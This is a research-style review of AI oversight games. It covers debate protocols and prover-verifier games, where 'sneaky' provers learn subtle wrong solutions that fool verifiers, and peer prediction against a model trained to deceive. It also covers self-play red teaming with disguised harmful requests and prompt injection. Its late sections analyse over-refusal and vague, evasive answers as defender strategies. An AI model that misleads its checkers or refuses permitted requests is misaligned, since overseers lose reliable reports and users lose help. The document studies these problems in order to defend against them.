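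If Alice instead says that all n of her sub-claims are true and that the claim depends on every one of them, a single mistake changes the verdict. Each sub-claim is then a sensitive block by itself and must have a weight of 1, so ρ = n.

### A random audit

The protocol follows from the dual. At each level, Alice splits the current claim and answers every sub-claim. She loses if her answers don't imply the answer she has already given. Bob then solves the linear program for her answers, and she loses if the solution is above an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t(i) divided by the sum of the weights, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. After d levels, the judge decides the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

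The proof that Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d works one level at a time. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let S be the set of sub-claims that she has also answered wrongly. Correcting her answers in S would change the verdict, because correct answers to all the sub-claims imply the correct answer to the claim. S is therefore a sensitive block, so its weights add up to at least 1, while all the weights add up to at most ρ. Bob's random choice lands in S with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has another wrong answer to defend. This happens at all d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d, in which case the judge sees a wrong answer at the bottom.

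With ρ = 4 and three levels, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. An honest Alice wins every run, so the judge can reject her answer after a single loss. The chance that a false claim survives N independent runs is at most (63/64)ᴺ, which falls below 5% at N = 191. Remembering earlier runs doesn't help Alice as long as Bob makes a fresh random choice each time. If every claim rests on 600 others, the full tree ends in 216 million questions, and the judge answers at most 191 of them.

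The table shows how these figures change with the type of argument Alice uses, if she uses the same type at all three levels. The probabilities are guaranteed minimums.

| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | Chance that one run catches a false claim | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers agree, and a majority is enough | 2 | 1/8 | 23 |
| Two thirds of papers agree | 4 | 1/64 | 191 |
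| 60% of papers agree | 6 | 1/216 | 646 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 50 | 1/125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All of 99 sub-claims must be true | 99 | 1/970,299 | about 2.9 million |

Bob doesn't need to know whether any of Alice's sub-claims is true. He only does a calculation and makes a random draw, and a trusted program could do both. Obfuscation fails against him because he isn't trying to find the error. This also makes the protocol closer to a tax audit than to a debate. The calculation may be hard for complicated rules, because the dual has one condition for every sensitive block and there can be almost 2^q such blocks. For a simple vote, the answer is obvious by symmetry.

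### In what sense is honesty dominant?

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. It is weakly dominant for Alice. If she knows how to split a true claim within the limit, she wins with certainty whatever Bob does. Lying does equally well if Bob never looks in the right place, but worse if he follows the rules.

Bob's sampling rule gives him at least a 1/64 chance of catching any lying Alice, but it is not always his best reply. If he knew that Alice always lied about the first paper on her list, he would do better to pick that paper every time. In a single run, the rule is therefore safe but not dominant in the textbook sense. Over 191 runs, however, it catches a false claim at least 95% of the time, so no other strategy can beat it by more than five percentage points.

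Even so, Bob can use one rule against every Alice, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, whereas prover-estimator debate has neither property.

But a single run gives Alice only a weak incentive to be honest. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an honest Alice averages 1 per run and a skilful liar can average up to 1 − 2/64, or about 0.97. An honest Alice who lost 2% of her runs through mistakes would average 0.96, less than the liar.

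A trainer could make the difference much larger by rewarding Alice only if she survives all 191 runs. A liar would then win at most 5% of the time, for an average of about −0.9. But this would also magnify the judge's mistakes. If human judges wrongly reject 1% of correct answers, an honest Alice survives all 191 runs only about 15% of the time. The theorem avoids this problem by defining the truth as whatever the oracle outputs.

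### True arguments that lose

Bob's check on sensitivity rejects some correct arguments. If the limit is 4, an honest Alice can't defend a true claim by saying that 50 of 99 papers support it, because one mistake about any of the 50 would overturn the verdict. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction. They argue that people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments but fails if one of them is wrong.

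That is reasonable for a survey of the literature but much less so for a mathematical proof, which needs every step. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about the 2025 protocol, Beth Barnes, who had led the physics experiments, pointed out that the protocol's stability requirement excludes proofs and any other argument in which errors can accumulate. The contract from the first protocol is also such an argument, since a single bad passage can make the whole document unacceptable.

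Splitting a proof into smaller groups of steps doesn't raise the guaranteed chance of catching an error. A proof of 1,024 steps can be written as one conjunction with ρ = 1,024, or as ten levels of two-part conjunctions with ρ = 2 at each level. Either way, that chance is 1/1,024 per run, no better than checking one step at random.

The restriction affects only one side of the question. If Alice says that a conjunction is false because one of its parts is false, then ρ = 1, since she can be wrong about the conjunction only if she is wrong about that part. So if a machine is safe only when all its parts are sound, it is much easier to show that it is unsafe than that it is safe, as in feature debate.

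Redundancy alone would be easy to get. In the same comments, Geoffrey Irving notes that an algebraic construction can turn any problem into one with plenty of independent evidence for each answer. But the new sub-claims may be ones that no debater can answer, so the proofs also require Alice to know the answer to every sub-claim that might come up. Barnes did not think that the 2025 protocol solved the examples from the original work on obfuscated arguments.

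Jacob Pfau suggested testing how often people and models can find stable arguments by asking whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Only the debaters, not the judge, can see the proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural for a textbook. Pfau thought it unclear what independent evidence would look like here.

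### The limits of a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same tree of sub-claims if it treats human judgment as a black box. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker, show it the whole tree at once and let it ask for m human verdicts. Suppose every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, the checker then needs

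m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

For ρ = 4, three levels and 95% reliability, that is at least 58 verdicts, compared with 191 for the protocol.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, all of Alice's answers are correct. In the second, she gives exactly the same argument, but just enough of the human verdicts are different to make her final answer wrong. The checker can tell the worlds apart only by asking for one of the verdicts that differ. Whatever pattern of questions it uses, there is some set of changed verdicts for which the probability that it asks for any of them is at most m/ρ^d. The proof assumes that every branch of the tree ends in a different question, since otherwise one verdict could settle many branches.

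These m verdicts include any that Bob looks up himself. A trained Bob would mostly predict what a person would say, so far fewer questions could reach a human. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the number to one, but Bob then has to work through the entire tree. With unlimited computing power, Bob would know where the error was, which is why the judge in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 result has so little to read. The factor ρ^d arises when Bob doesn't know where to look.

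A black box is also a very pessimistic model of human judgment, because no verdict helps predict another, whereas real verdicts follow patterns. For example, if Bob has learned that one laboratory's papers are unreliable, he can check those first. The lower bound does not rule out protocols that use such knowledge.

A dishonest debater can also exploit patterns in judges' errors. One commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined judges who always rate cheerful claims as more probable than gloomy ones. Alice writes the sub-claims and, in that protocol, chooses which one to pursue, so she could steer the debate towards claims where this bias helps her. Irving agreed that systematic human errors are a serious problem. Debate is a faster way to reach the result of a very long human evaluation, so it can repeat that evaluation's mistakes. The theorems show that honest debaters can defend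 the conclusion careful people would reach, but that conclusion may be false.

The second debater is unnecessary for computations with certain kinds of structure. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which has an incentive to be truthful. They design proofs for a single untrusted prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) showed that no such proof can work for every computation that uses a black box, because the verifier has to check all the black box's verdicts if the result depends on every one. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the verdicts change. The verifier then needs to check a number of verdicts proportional to 1/ε, provided the prover has limited computing power.

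This is a stricter form of the condition Li and colleagues use. When 400 of 600 papers support a claim, the outcome of the vote stays the same even with errors in just under a sixth of the papers, so 1/ε is about 6. The value of ρ is 4, because Bob can skip the papers that Alice counts against the claim. The single-prover method also requires everyone to agree on the whole computation in advance, whereas in debate Alice can decide how to split each claim when she gets to it.

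Chen and colleagues' other method also works for delicate arguments. It needs only one query, but the black box must be a low-degree polynomial, a formula whose values at some points constrain its values everywhere else. Any database can be converted into this form. Nobody knows how to convert human judgment this way, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods will carry over, because that would essentially require reading the code that implements a person's judgment.

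## When does a prover gain by misleading its verifier?

In the single-prover methods that Chen and colleagues adapt, a mathematician designs the verifier's checks in advance and proves that they work, whereas the two models in a prover-verifier game have to discover suitable checks by playing. In the version by Anil and colleagues, the prover sees the problem and sends the verifier one message. The verifier replies with a probability q that the answer is "yes". The prover's loss is −log q whatever the right answer is, so it always benefits from a higher q. The verifier's loss is −log q if the right answer is "yes" and −log(1 − q) if it is "no".

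The prover and verifier are opponents only when the right answer is "no". In that case, the prover gains from any message that raises q. Whether such a message exists depends on the rule the verifier has learned for reading messages, and that rule depends on the order of play.

### Eight orders of play

Choosing a strategy here means fixing the weights of a neural network. The prover can choose before, after or at the same time as the verifier, and the problem can appear at any point in the sequence, which makes eight games. For each game, Anil and colleagues work out whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether the converse holds.

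| Order of play | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players at once, then the problem | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | The prover sends uninformative messages |
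| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, both players at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

In the four games with a trivial verifier, the verifier chooses its rule after seeing the problem. Its loss compares its output with the right answer, so the best rule is a constant output, such as "always say yes". This rule has zero loss on that problem without the verifier reading a proof, but it is useless for the next problem.

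If both players choose their strategies simultaneously, before the problem is known, the verifier needs a rule that works for many problems. But there is still an equilibrium in which it ignores the prover, like the babbling equilibrium in cheap talk. Since the verifier ignores its messages, the prover has no reason to make them meaningful, so the verifier has no reason to read them.

A prover that commits first, before the problem appears, has a reason to send meaningless messages. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda technique of putting out so much material that people can't tell what is true.

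### A message that cannot be forged

In the smallest game that Anil and colleagues study, the verifier must determine whether a bit is 0 or 1, each equally likely. It sees only the prover's message, which can be either the bit's true value or a blank. The game is called the binary erasure channel, after communication lines that can lose a bit but never flip it.

Suppose the prover moves first and commits to revealing every bit. The verifier learns to believe it and sets q = 0 whenever the bit is 0, so the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover commits to sending only blanks, the verifier's best answer is q = 1/2, and the prover loses log 2, or about 0.69, per problem. Proving some of the 1s is also worse for the prover than proving none. If it proves half of them and otherwise sends blanks, the bit is 0 in two thirds of the blank cases, so the verifier answers a blank with q = 1/3. The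 prover then loses nothing on a quarter of the problems and 1.10 on each of the rest, for an average of 0.82.

The average value of q is 1/2 in all three cases, so a prover rewarded with q itself would get the same average reward however much it revealed. With the logarithm, a confident "no" lowers the prover's reward more than a confident "yes" raises it, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives the same result for any payoff that is strictly concave in the other side's belief.

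If the players move at the same time, the prover takes the verifier's current rule as given. With q = 1/3 for a blank and q = 1 for a "1", it should prove every 1 it sees. All the blanks then come from 0s, and the verifier learns to reject them, much as buyers in Milgrom's model treat a seller's silence as bad news. Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches this outcome in the erasure game if the prover starts by sending every permitted message some of the time and the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

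### Why the verifier should commit first

A verifier that commits first has to expect the prover's best reply. It incurs a loss if its rule accepts a false proof of some claim, because the prover will find that proof, or if its rule rejects every proof of some true claim. A complete and sound rule avoids any loss, because the prover then sends correct proofs of true claims and has no message that would get a false claim accepted. So if the verifier can use such a rule, every equilibrium must be complete and sound.

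The verifier must also commit to its rule before it sees the problem, since otherwise a constant answer does just as well. The prover can choose its strategy before or after the problem appears, because no message can mislead a verifier that follows a sound rule.

In this game, the prover gains by misleading the verifier exactly when the verifier's rule is unsound. But a sound rule does not make the prover honest. In another experiment, Anil and colleagues used small images that each contained a red or a blue plus sign, and the prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where. When the plus was blue, the prover sent its position. When it was red, the prover sent the position of whatever looked most like a blue plus, since it had nothing to lose by trying, and the verifier looked there and rejected the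 claim.

A verifier can reach high accuracy during training without learning to check proofs, by relying on some irrelevant feature of the prover's messages that happens to go with true claims. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier, then attacked it by training the prover further and by directly optimising the messages to get a "yes". For comparison, they also trained a verifier with a cooperative prover, which was trained to help it reach the right answer.

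In the erasure game, both verifiers accepted every true claim under attack. The one trained against an adversary also rejected every false claim (a score of 1.0), while the one trained with a partner rejected none (0.0). The paper's tables label these scores as precision, but the captions' label, specificity (the share of false claims rejected), must be right, because half the bits were 1s and a verifier that accepts everything would have a precision of 0.5. Cooperating players can agree on any signal for "yes", including a blank, which an adversary can also send.

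The image results were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99 for the adversarially trained verifier and 0.0 for the other. But these are the best results from four training runs, at the best point in training, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout.

### More questions and a small risk of error

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) object in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the theorem about verifiers that commit first requires the verifier never to accept a false claim. Under that requirement, a game with a single message can settle only problems in NP. Interactive proofs get much of their power from letting the verifier ask questions and accept a small risk of error.

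Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if the chance of rejecting a true claim and the chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1, even on the worst problem of each kind. This is stricter than it looks, because repetition reduces the errors. If a verifier accepts any true claim with probability 0.6 and any false claim with probability at most 0.4, a majority vote over 301 independent runs is right more than 99.9% of the time.

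But a verifier trained for average accuracy may learn a useless rule. If 98% of the claims it receives are true, always answering "yes" is right 98% of the time, while a single run of the valid proof system is right only 60% of the time. Hammond and Adam-Day conclude that once errors are possible, an equilibrium of the one-message game need not be a valid proof system, and a valid proof system need not be an equilibrium.

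In Hammond and Adam-Day's own game, the losses depend on the worst cases. Let c be the verifier's error rate on the true claim it handles worst, and s its error rate on the false claim it handles worst. The verifier minimises c + s and the prover minimises c − s. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate Stackelberg equilibria of this game with the verifier as leader. Because the worst cases are hard to find in training, they suggest adding a third player to search for them, but they trained on average performance in their experiments.

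Questions help the verifier because the prover can't prepare for all of them. Two networks of points have the same structure if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. In experiments with networks of about ten points, verifiers that could ask such questions learned to classify matching pairs almost perfectly. Verifiers in the one-message game did not improve, since they could not ask anything. Verifiers in debate and in games with two provers did not improve either. Hammond and Adam-Day think the questioning strategy is harder to learn in those games.

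In theory, adding a second prover expands the class of problems the game can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, as cross-examination does in debate. The two provers may agree on a story beforehand but cannot talk to each other while the verifier questions them separately.

Hammond and Adam-Day also tested the games on code. GPT-4o, the prover, discussed Python programs with GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, which had to decide whether each program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Every game produced a modestly more accurate verifier than training a verifier alone did. The gain was largest, at around 11%, for the games with several rounds of questions and one or two provers.

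Some of that gain probably came from the training method. After each round, the models trained only on conversations that had ended in the right verdict, and this made a lone verifier that already tended to answer "no" do so more and more often. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected for this by sometimes replacing the verifier's verdict with the true one, the lone verifier became much more accurate.

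### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family for their one-message game. They first trained a model only to answer grade-school mathematics problems correctly. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became mostly unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

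In the game, one model plays both the helpful and the sneaky role. The theory requires that any solution that fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) earn more than any that does not, and that among solutions that fit, a more convincing one earn more. A helpful prover therefore never gains by convincing the verifier of a wrong answer, while a sneaky prover is rewarded for doing so. The helpful prover's incentive to answer correctly comes from the answer key, and the verifier affects only how it presents its solutions. However, the key contains only final answers, so a right answer reached by faulty steps still counts as correct.

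Kirchner and colleagues started each round by training a fresh verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from all the earlier provers. They then trained the prover against that verifier until its sneaky solutions were as convincing as its helpful ones. They tried three reward rules, all based on the score the verifier gives a solution.

| Rule | Prover's reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed relative convincingness | For a score above the average of the prover's attempts: the difference, positive if the solution fits the role and negative if not. For any other score: −1 | Sneaky provers needed longer to succeed in later rounds |
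| Correctness-gated convincingness | The score if the solution fits the role, and −2 if not | Sneaky provers did not consistently need longer |
| Convincingness alone ("goodharting") | The score, with no roles | Verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but people did not judge the solutions significantly better |

The signed rule worked best, although it breaks the theory's conditions. Under this rule, a helpful prover earns −0.1 for a wrong solution that scores 0.1 above average, but −1 for a right solution that scores just below average. The correctness-gated rule comes closer to the conditions but trained worse verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues think this is because the prover's two roles quickly developed different styles. A very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training, so the verifier could do well by recognising which role wrote a solution, without checking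 the mathematics. With the signed rule, such a classifier did little better than chance by the last round.

The sneaky solutions also became subtler. An early one discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" at length. A later one calculated what two flatmates would each pay for paint. It correctly added up an area of 1,150 square feet, but then divided by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the number of gallons needed from three to four, and each flatmate's share from 75 dollars to 100.

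In the main human study, 75 people judged the helpful prover's solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. They became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. People's accuracy on them fell over the rounds, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with only ten people, who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. Practice should have raised accuracy, but fatigue could have lowered it even if the solutions had not become more deceptive. The finding that convincingness alone didn't help people also comes from this pilot.

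The verifier's size also mattered. Kirchner and colleagues varied its training compute from one ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount. Training went similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With the smallest verifier, training was unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. With a verifier as large as the prover, the provers solved problems well, but their solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust. This may be because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Poor training settings might also explain both failures.

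### What does checkability cost?

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracies at about 60% and 80%, a gap known as the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that much of this gap was avoidable, because their prover had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier checked. Rough work that helps a model think can look unconvincing, so training the prover to be convincing discourages it.

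Kim and Lee first train a solver only to get the right answers and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one. Kim and Lee prove that in the Stackelberg equilibria of this game, with the verifier as leader, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts the translator's proofs of correct answers and rejects all proofs of incorrect ones.

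Kim and Lee tested the game on grade-school mathematics, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9%. A prover they trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%, compared with 9.6% for the untrained model.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of separating the tasks. The ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. The translator's proofs became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, so we don't know whether people could check these proofs more accurately. The models were small and several years old.

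A faithful translator in this game must keep the solver's answer but need not report how the solver reached it. On the 43% of test problems that the solver gets wrong, a faithful translator therefore argues for a wrong answer. In the game the theorem covers, it earns more if that argument is convincing, so it gains by misleading the verifier just as the sneaky translator does. In training, Kim and Lee change the reward so that a faithful translator loses more the further its proof of a wrong answer scores above the average of its attempts. They can do this only because they know which answers are wrong.

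### What if nobody knows the answer?

All the verifiers above learned from problems with known answers. In the games with helpful and sneaky roles, the prover's reward also depends on those answers. If trainers replaced them with human raters' opinions, the helpful prover would earn its reward by agreeing with the raters, even when it could predict that they would be wrong. In those cases, the sneaky prover would earn its reward by giving the right answer.

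In the experiments with convincingness alone, the prover's reward contained no answer key. Kirchner and colleagues let each round run until the prover was right on less than 20% of its training problems. Against early verifiers, its accuracy fell that low while its scores kept rising. They then added its solutions, labelled as correct or incorrect, to the next verifier's training data. After enough rounds, the prover's accuracy did not collapse within 8,000 training steps against some of the verifiers. So the prover's reward may not need the answer key if the verifier has already learned from it, but someone still has to label the solutions that fooled the verifier.

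Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers will also write checkable solutions in subjects without known answers. They trained on only one set of problems, so they could not test this. A verifier that has learned to recognise sound arithmetic may be no better at judging medical or political arguments, and the prover would then gain by misleading it there.

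Labels are unnecessary if someone can write out the verifier's rules. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one such method, Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier questions a trained model about every answer. The verifier must be sound against every possible prover, so misleading it should almost never work, but soundness requires a precise definition of a correct answer. The paper itself studies the harder case in which the verifier is a person who may make mistakes.

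Another approach is to compare models' answers with each other. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) does this with peer prediction, a method from economics. A small model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give a certain answer, before and after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one, so it scores well if its answer helps the expert predict the first participant's.

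Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If both report honestly, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An expert who knows this and sees one model's answer raises its estimate that the other will give the same answer from 0.5 to 0.68. An honest model then scores log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 when the other agrees and log(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 when it does not, an average of 0.07. A model that always reports the opposite of what it believes agrees with an honest one only 32% of the time and averages −0.21.

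Nobody needs to know the right answer to calculate these scores. The game is also not zero-sum, since both models can earn a positive score by being honest. Qiu and colleagues rely on a theorem that honesty is an equilibrium if all the participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score. But some may give an equal score. If both models in the example report the opposite of what they believe, they still agree 68% of the time and average a score of 0.07.

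Qiu and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained to give deceptive answers. They scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive, and trained the deceptive model to prefer the high-scoring answers. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a conventional AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

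This is encouraging, but it was an easy test of the incentives. Only one of the four copies was told to lie. The researchers also generated and scored all the answers before training began, so the model could not search for answers that would exploit the score. Their theorems cover only a single liar among honest participants, and collusion remains an open problem. Copies of one model could be especially prone to it, because they tend to make the same mistakes and could settle on the same lie without communicating. Even honest copies will score well if they all believe the same false answer.

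## Does self-play red teaming teach the defender to be safe or to be evasive?

The attacker in a red-teaming game, like a sneaky prover, earns its reward by deception. It disguises harmful requests as harmless and harmless requests as harmful. It is still unclear what the defender learns from facing it. When one set of weights plays both roles, the attacker's habits might also carry over to the model's other work.

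### Refusal as a fallback

Liu and colleagues start from an idealised game. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. A plain refusal scores 0 because it is safe but useless. Liu and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium, no prompt can make the defender's reply score below 0.

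Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score at −1, so the attacker's equilibrium strategy must keep the score at −1 or lower. But a defender that refused everything would score 0 against any attacker. The defender would therefore gain by switching to refusal, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

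"Safe" in this theorem means safe according to the reward model. If the reward model overlooks some kind of harmful reply, training rewards neither the attacker for eliciting it nor the defender for avoiding it. To check whether their results depended on WildGuard, the classifier that supplied the rewards, Liu and colleagues trained with a different classifier and tested with WildGuard. Safety still improved, so the gains don't come from one classifier's quirks, although two classifiers can overlook the same harmful replies.

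### The defender that refuses everything

The proof uses refusing everything only as a fallback, but it can also be the defender's equilibrium strategy. Suppose the attacker has a prompt on which no reply scores above 0, such as a request for help with a crime. If the attacker always sends it, a defender that refuses everything already scores as much as it can. The attacker can't do better either, because every other prompt would also draw a refusal and score 0. This pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium and satisfies the theorem. But the defender would also refuse harmless requests, such as how to boil an egg. A good explanation might score 0.9, but refusing to give one doesn't lower the defender's score in the game because the attacker never sends that prompt.

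*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Refusing the question about eggs is not a best reply, so blanket refusal is no longer an equilibrium.

The stricter concept also strengthens the safety guarantee. A Nash equilibrium constrains only the defender's average score on each prompt, so the defender might answer a prompt the attacker never sends perfectly half the time and dangerously the other half. A defender that always gives a best reply uses only replies with the highest available score. Because the defender can always refuse, that score is at least 0, so every reply is safe.

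Wen and colleagues approximate the stricter equilibrium with two separate models, freezing each while the other learns. In training, however, the defender practises only on the prompts it receives, so if the attacker stops sending some kind of prompt, the defender's replies to it depend on how well its other training generalises.

Liu and colleagues' practical remedy is to make half of the 26,000 seed requests harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender sees the rest unchanged. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's total. If both amounts are one point, the defender's reward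 is as follows.

| Defender's reply | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +2 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | −2 | 0 |
| Harmless answer, useful or not | 0 | +2 |

Blanket refusal is not an equilibrium of this game. If the defender refuses everything, the attacker's best response is to send only harmless requests, and the defender would then do better by answering them.

The attacker also gains or loses points according to whether its rewritten request keeps the intent of the original. Otherwise it could turn harmless seeds into harmful requests, leaving the defender with few harmless ones to learn from. This happened when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and the share of rewrites that kept the original intent fell to about 60%.

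### Is the game still zero-sum?

The attacker's reward for preserving intent has no counterpart for the defender, so the full game isn't zero-sum. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own version, in which the attacker also earns a bonus for variety, isn't zero-sum. Liu and colleagues instead treat the extra rewards as limits on the strategies each side may use. The payoffs within those limits are zero-sum, and the theorem then covers any attacker that stays within them. The training penalties enforce the limits only approximately.

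This interpretation creates a problem that Liu and colleagues don't discuss. Their proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, but one of their limits forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests. The proof therefore needs a different fallback, and a defender that gives a vague, harmless answer to every request would work because its score in the table is never below 0.

### Harmless but useless

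That defender shows that the practical reward doesn't measure how useful an answer is. A vague answer to a harmless request earns 2 points, the same as a useful one, as long as the classifier doesn't count it as a refusal. Let h be the probability that a request is harmful, and suppose that a direct answer to a harmful request would do harm. Answering directly then earns 2 − 4h on average, answering vaguely earns 2 − 2h, and refusing earns 2h. The vague answer therefore weakly dominates the direct one, earning the same when h is 0 and more whenever h is above 0. It also earns more than refusing whenever h is below 1/2.

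Requiring a best reply to every prompt doesn't stop the defender from being evasive. Wen and colleagues also reward the defender only for avoiding harm and for refusing the right requests, so a vague answer to a harmless request is one of the defender's best replies.

The reward model in the idealised game was supposed to rate helpfulness as well. In practice, Liu and colleagues use two methods outside the game. They penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and they also train it on 30,000 harmless examples with answers written by the original model, because training on the game alone could make ordinary conversation worse. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. The win rate of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 36.9% to 21.0% after self-play alone, but was 38.1% when the extra examples were included.

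Most of that fall probably comes from having the model write out private reasoning before each reply, not from evasion. When the same model trained by self-play without this step, its win rate was 37.7%. Wen and colleagues don't require this step of their defender, yet the win rate of their 14-billion-parameter model still fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. The win rates of their two smaller models hardly changed. None of these figures directly measures how often a defender was vague.

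Other designs reward usefulness within the game. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scores how relevant and detailed the replies to harmless requests are. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a judge compares two replies. It picks the more helpful reply if the request is harmless, and the one that better deflects the request by offering safe information on a related subject if it is harmful.

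Paulus and colleagues also object to giving the attacker the exact negative of the defender's reward. The attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. Instead, they reward the attacker when a harmful request gets a helpful reply or a harmless request gets a deflection. The attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

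OpenAI's GPT-Red trains mostly on prompt injection, planting instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Wallace and colleagues reward the attacker if the defender follows the planted instruction. If the defender ignores the instruction but abandons its user's task, neither side wins. A defender that stopped work whenever something looked suspicious would therefore earn very little reward.

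### What the defenders learned

Attack success rates alone can make an evasive defender look safe. The table compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using results from Wen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, who used the same testing procedure. The second column gives the share of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful reply. The other columns give the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

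| Training | Successful attacks | Disguised harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Liu and colleagues' self-play | 44.2% | 98.0% | 90.4% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| MAGIC without an attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| MAGIC with a frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| MAGIC with an ordinary model as attacker | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
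| DACE | 6.8% | 99.4% | 94.0% |

All three reduced versions of MAGIC resisted more attacks than the full method, but each refused many more harmless requests of at least one kind. The version without an attacker answered nearly every plain harmless request but refused half of the disguised ones. Training against a strong, adapting attacker therefore made this defender less evasive but somewhat less resistant to attacks.

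Liu and colleagues found the opposite trade-off when they compared self-play with training on a fixed set of prompts. With self-play, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 37.2% of the time, down from 50.5%, but the model also answered fewer disguised harmless requests (96.9%, down from 98.8%). Both the self-play model and the fixed-prompt model had trained on the extra harmless examples.

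DACE has the best figures in the first two columns. The classifier that scored these replies also supplied DACE's training reward, but DACE still outperformed MAGIC when Yu and colleagues used two other judges.

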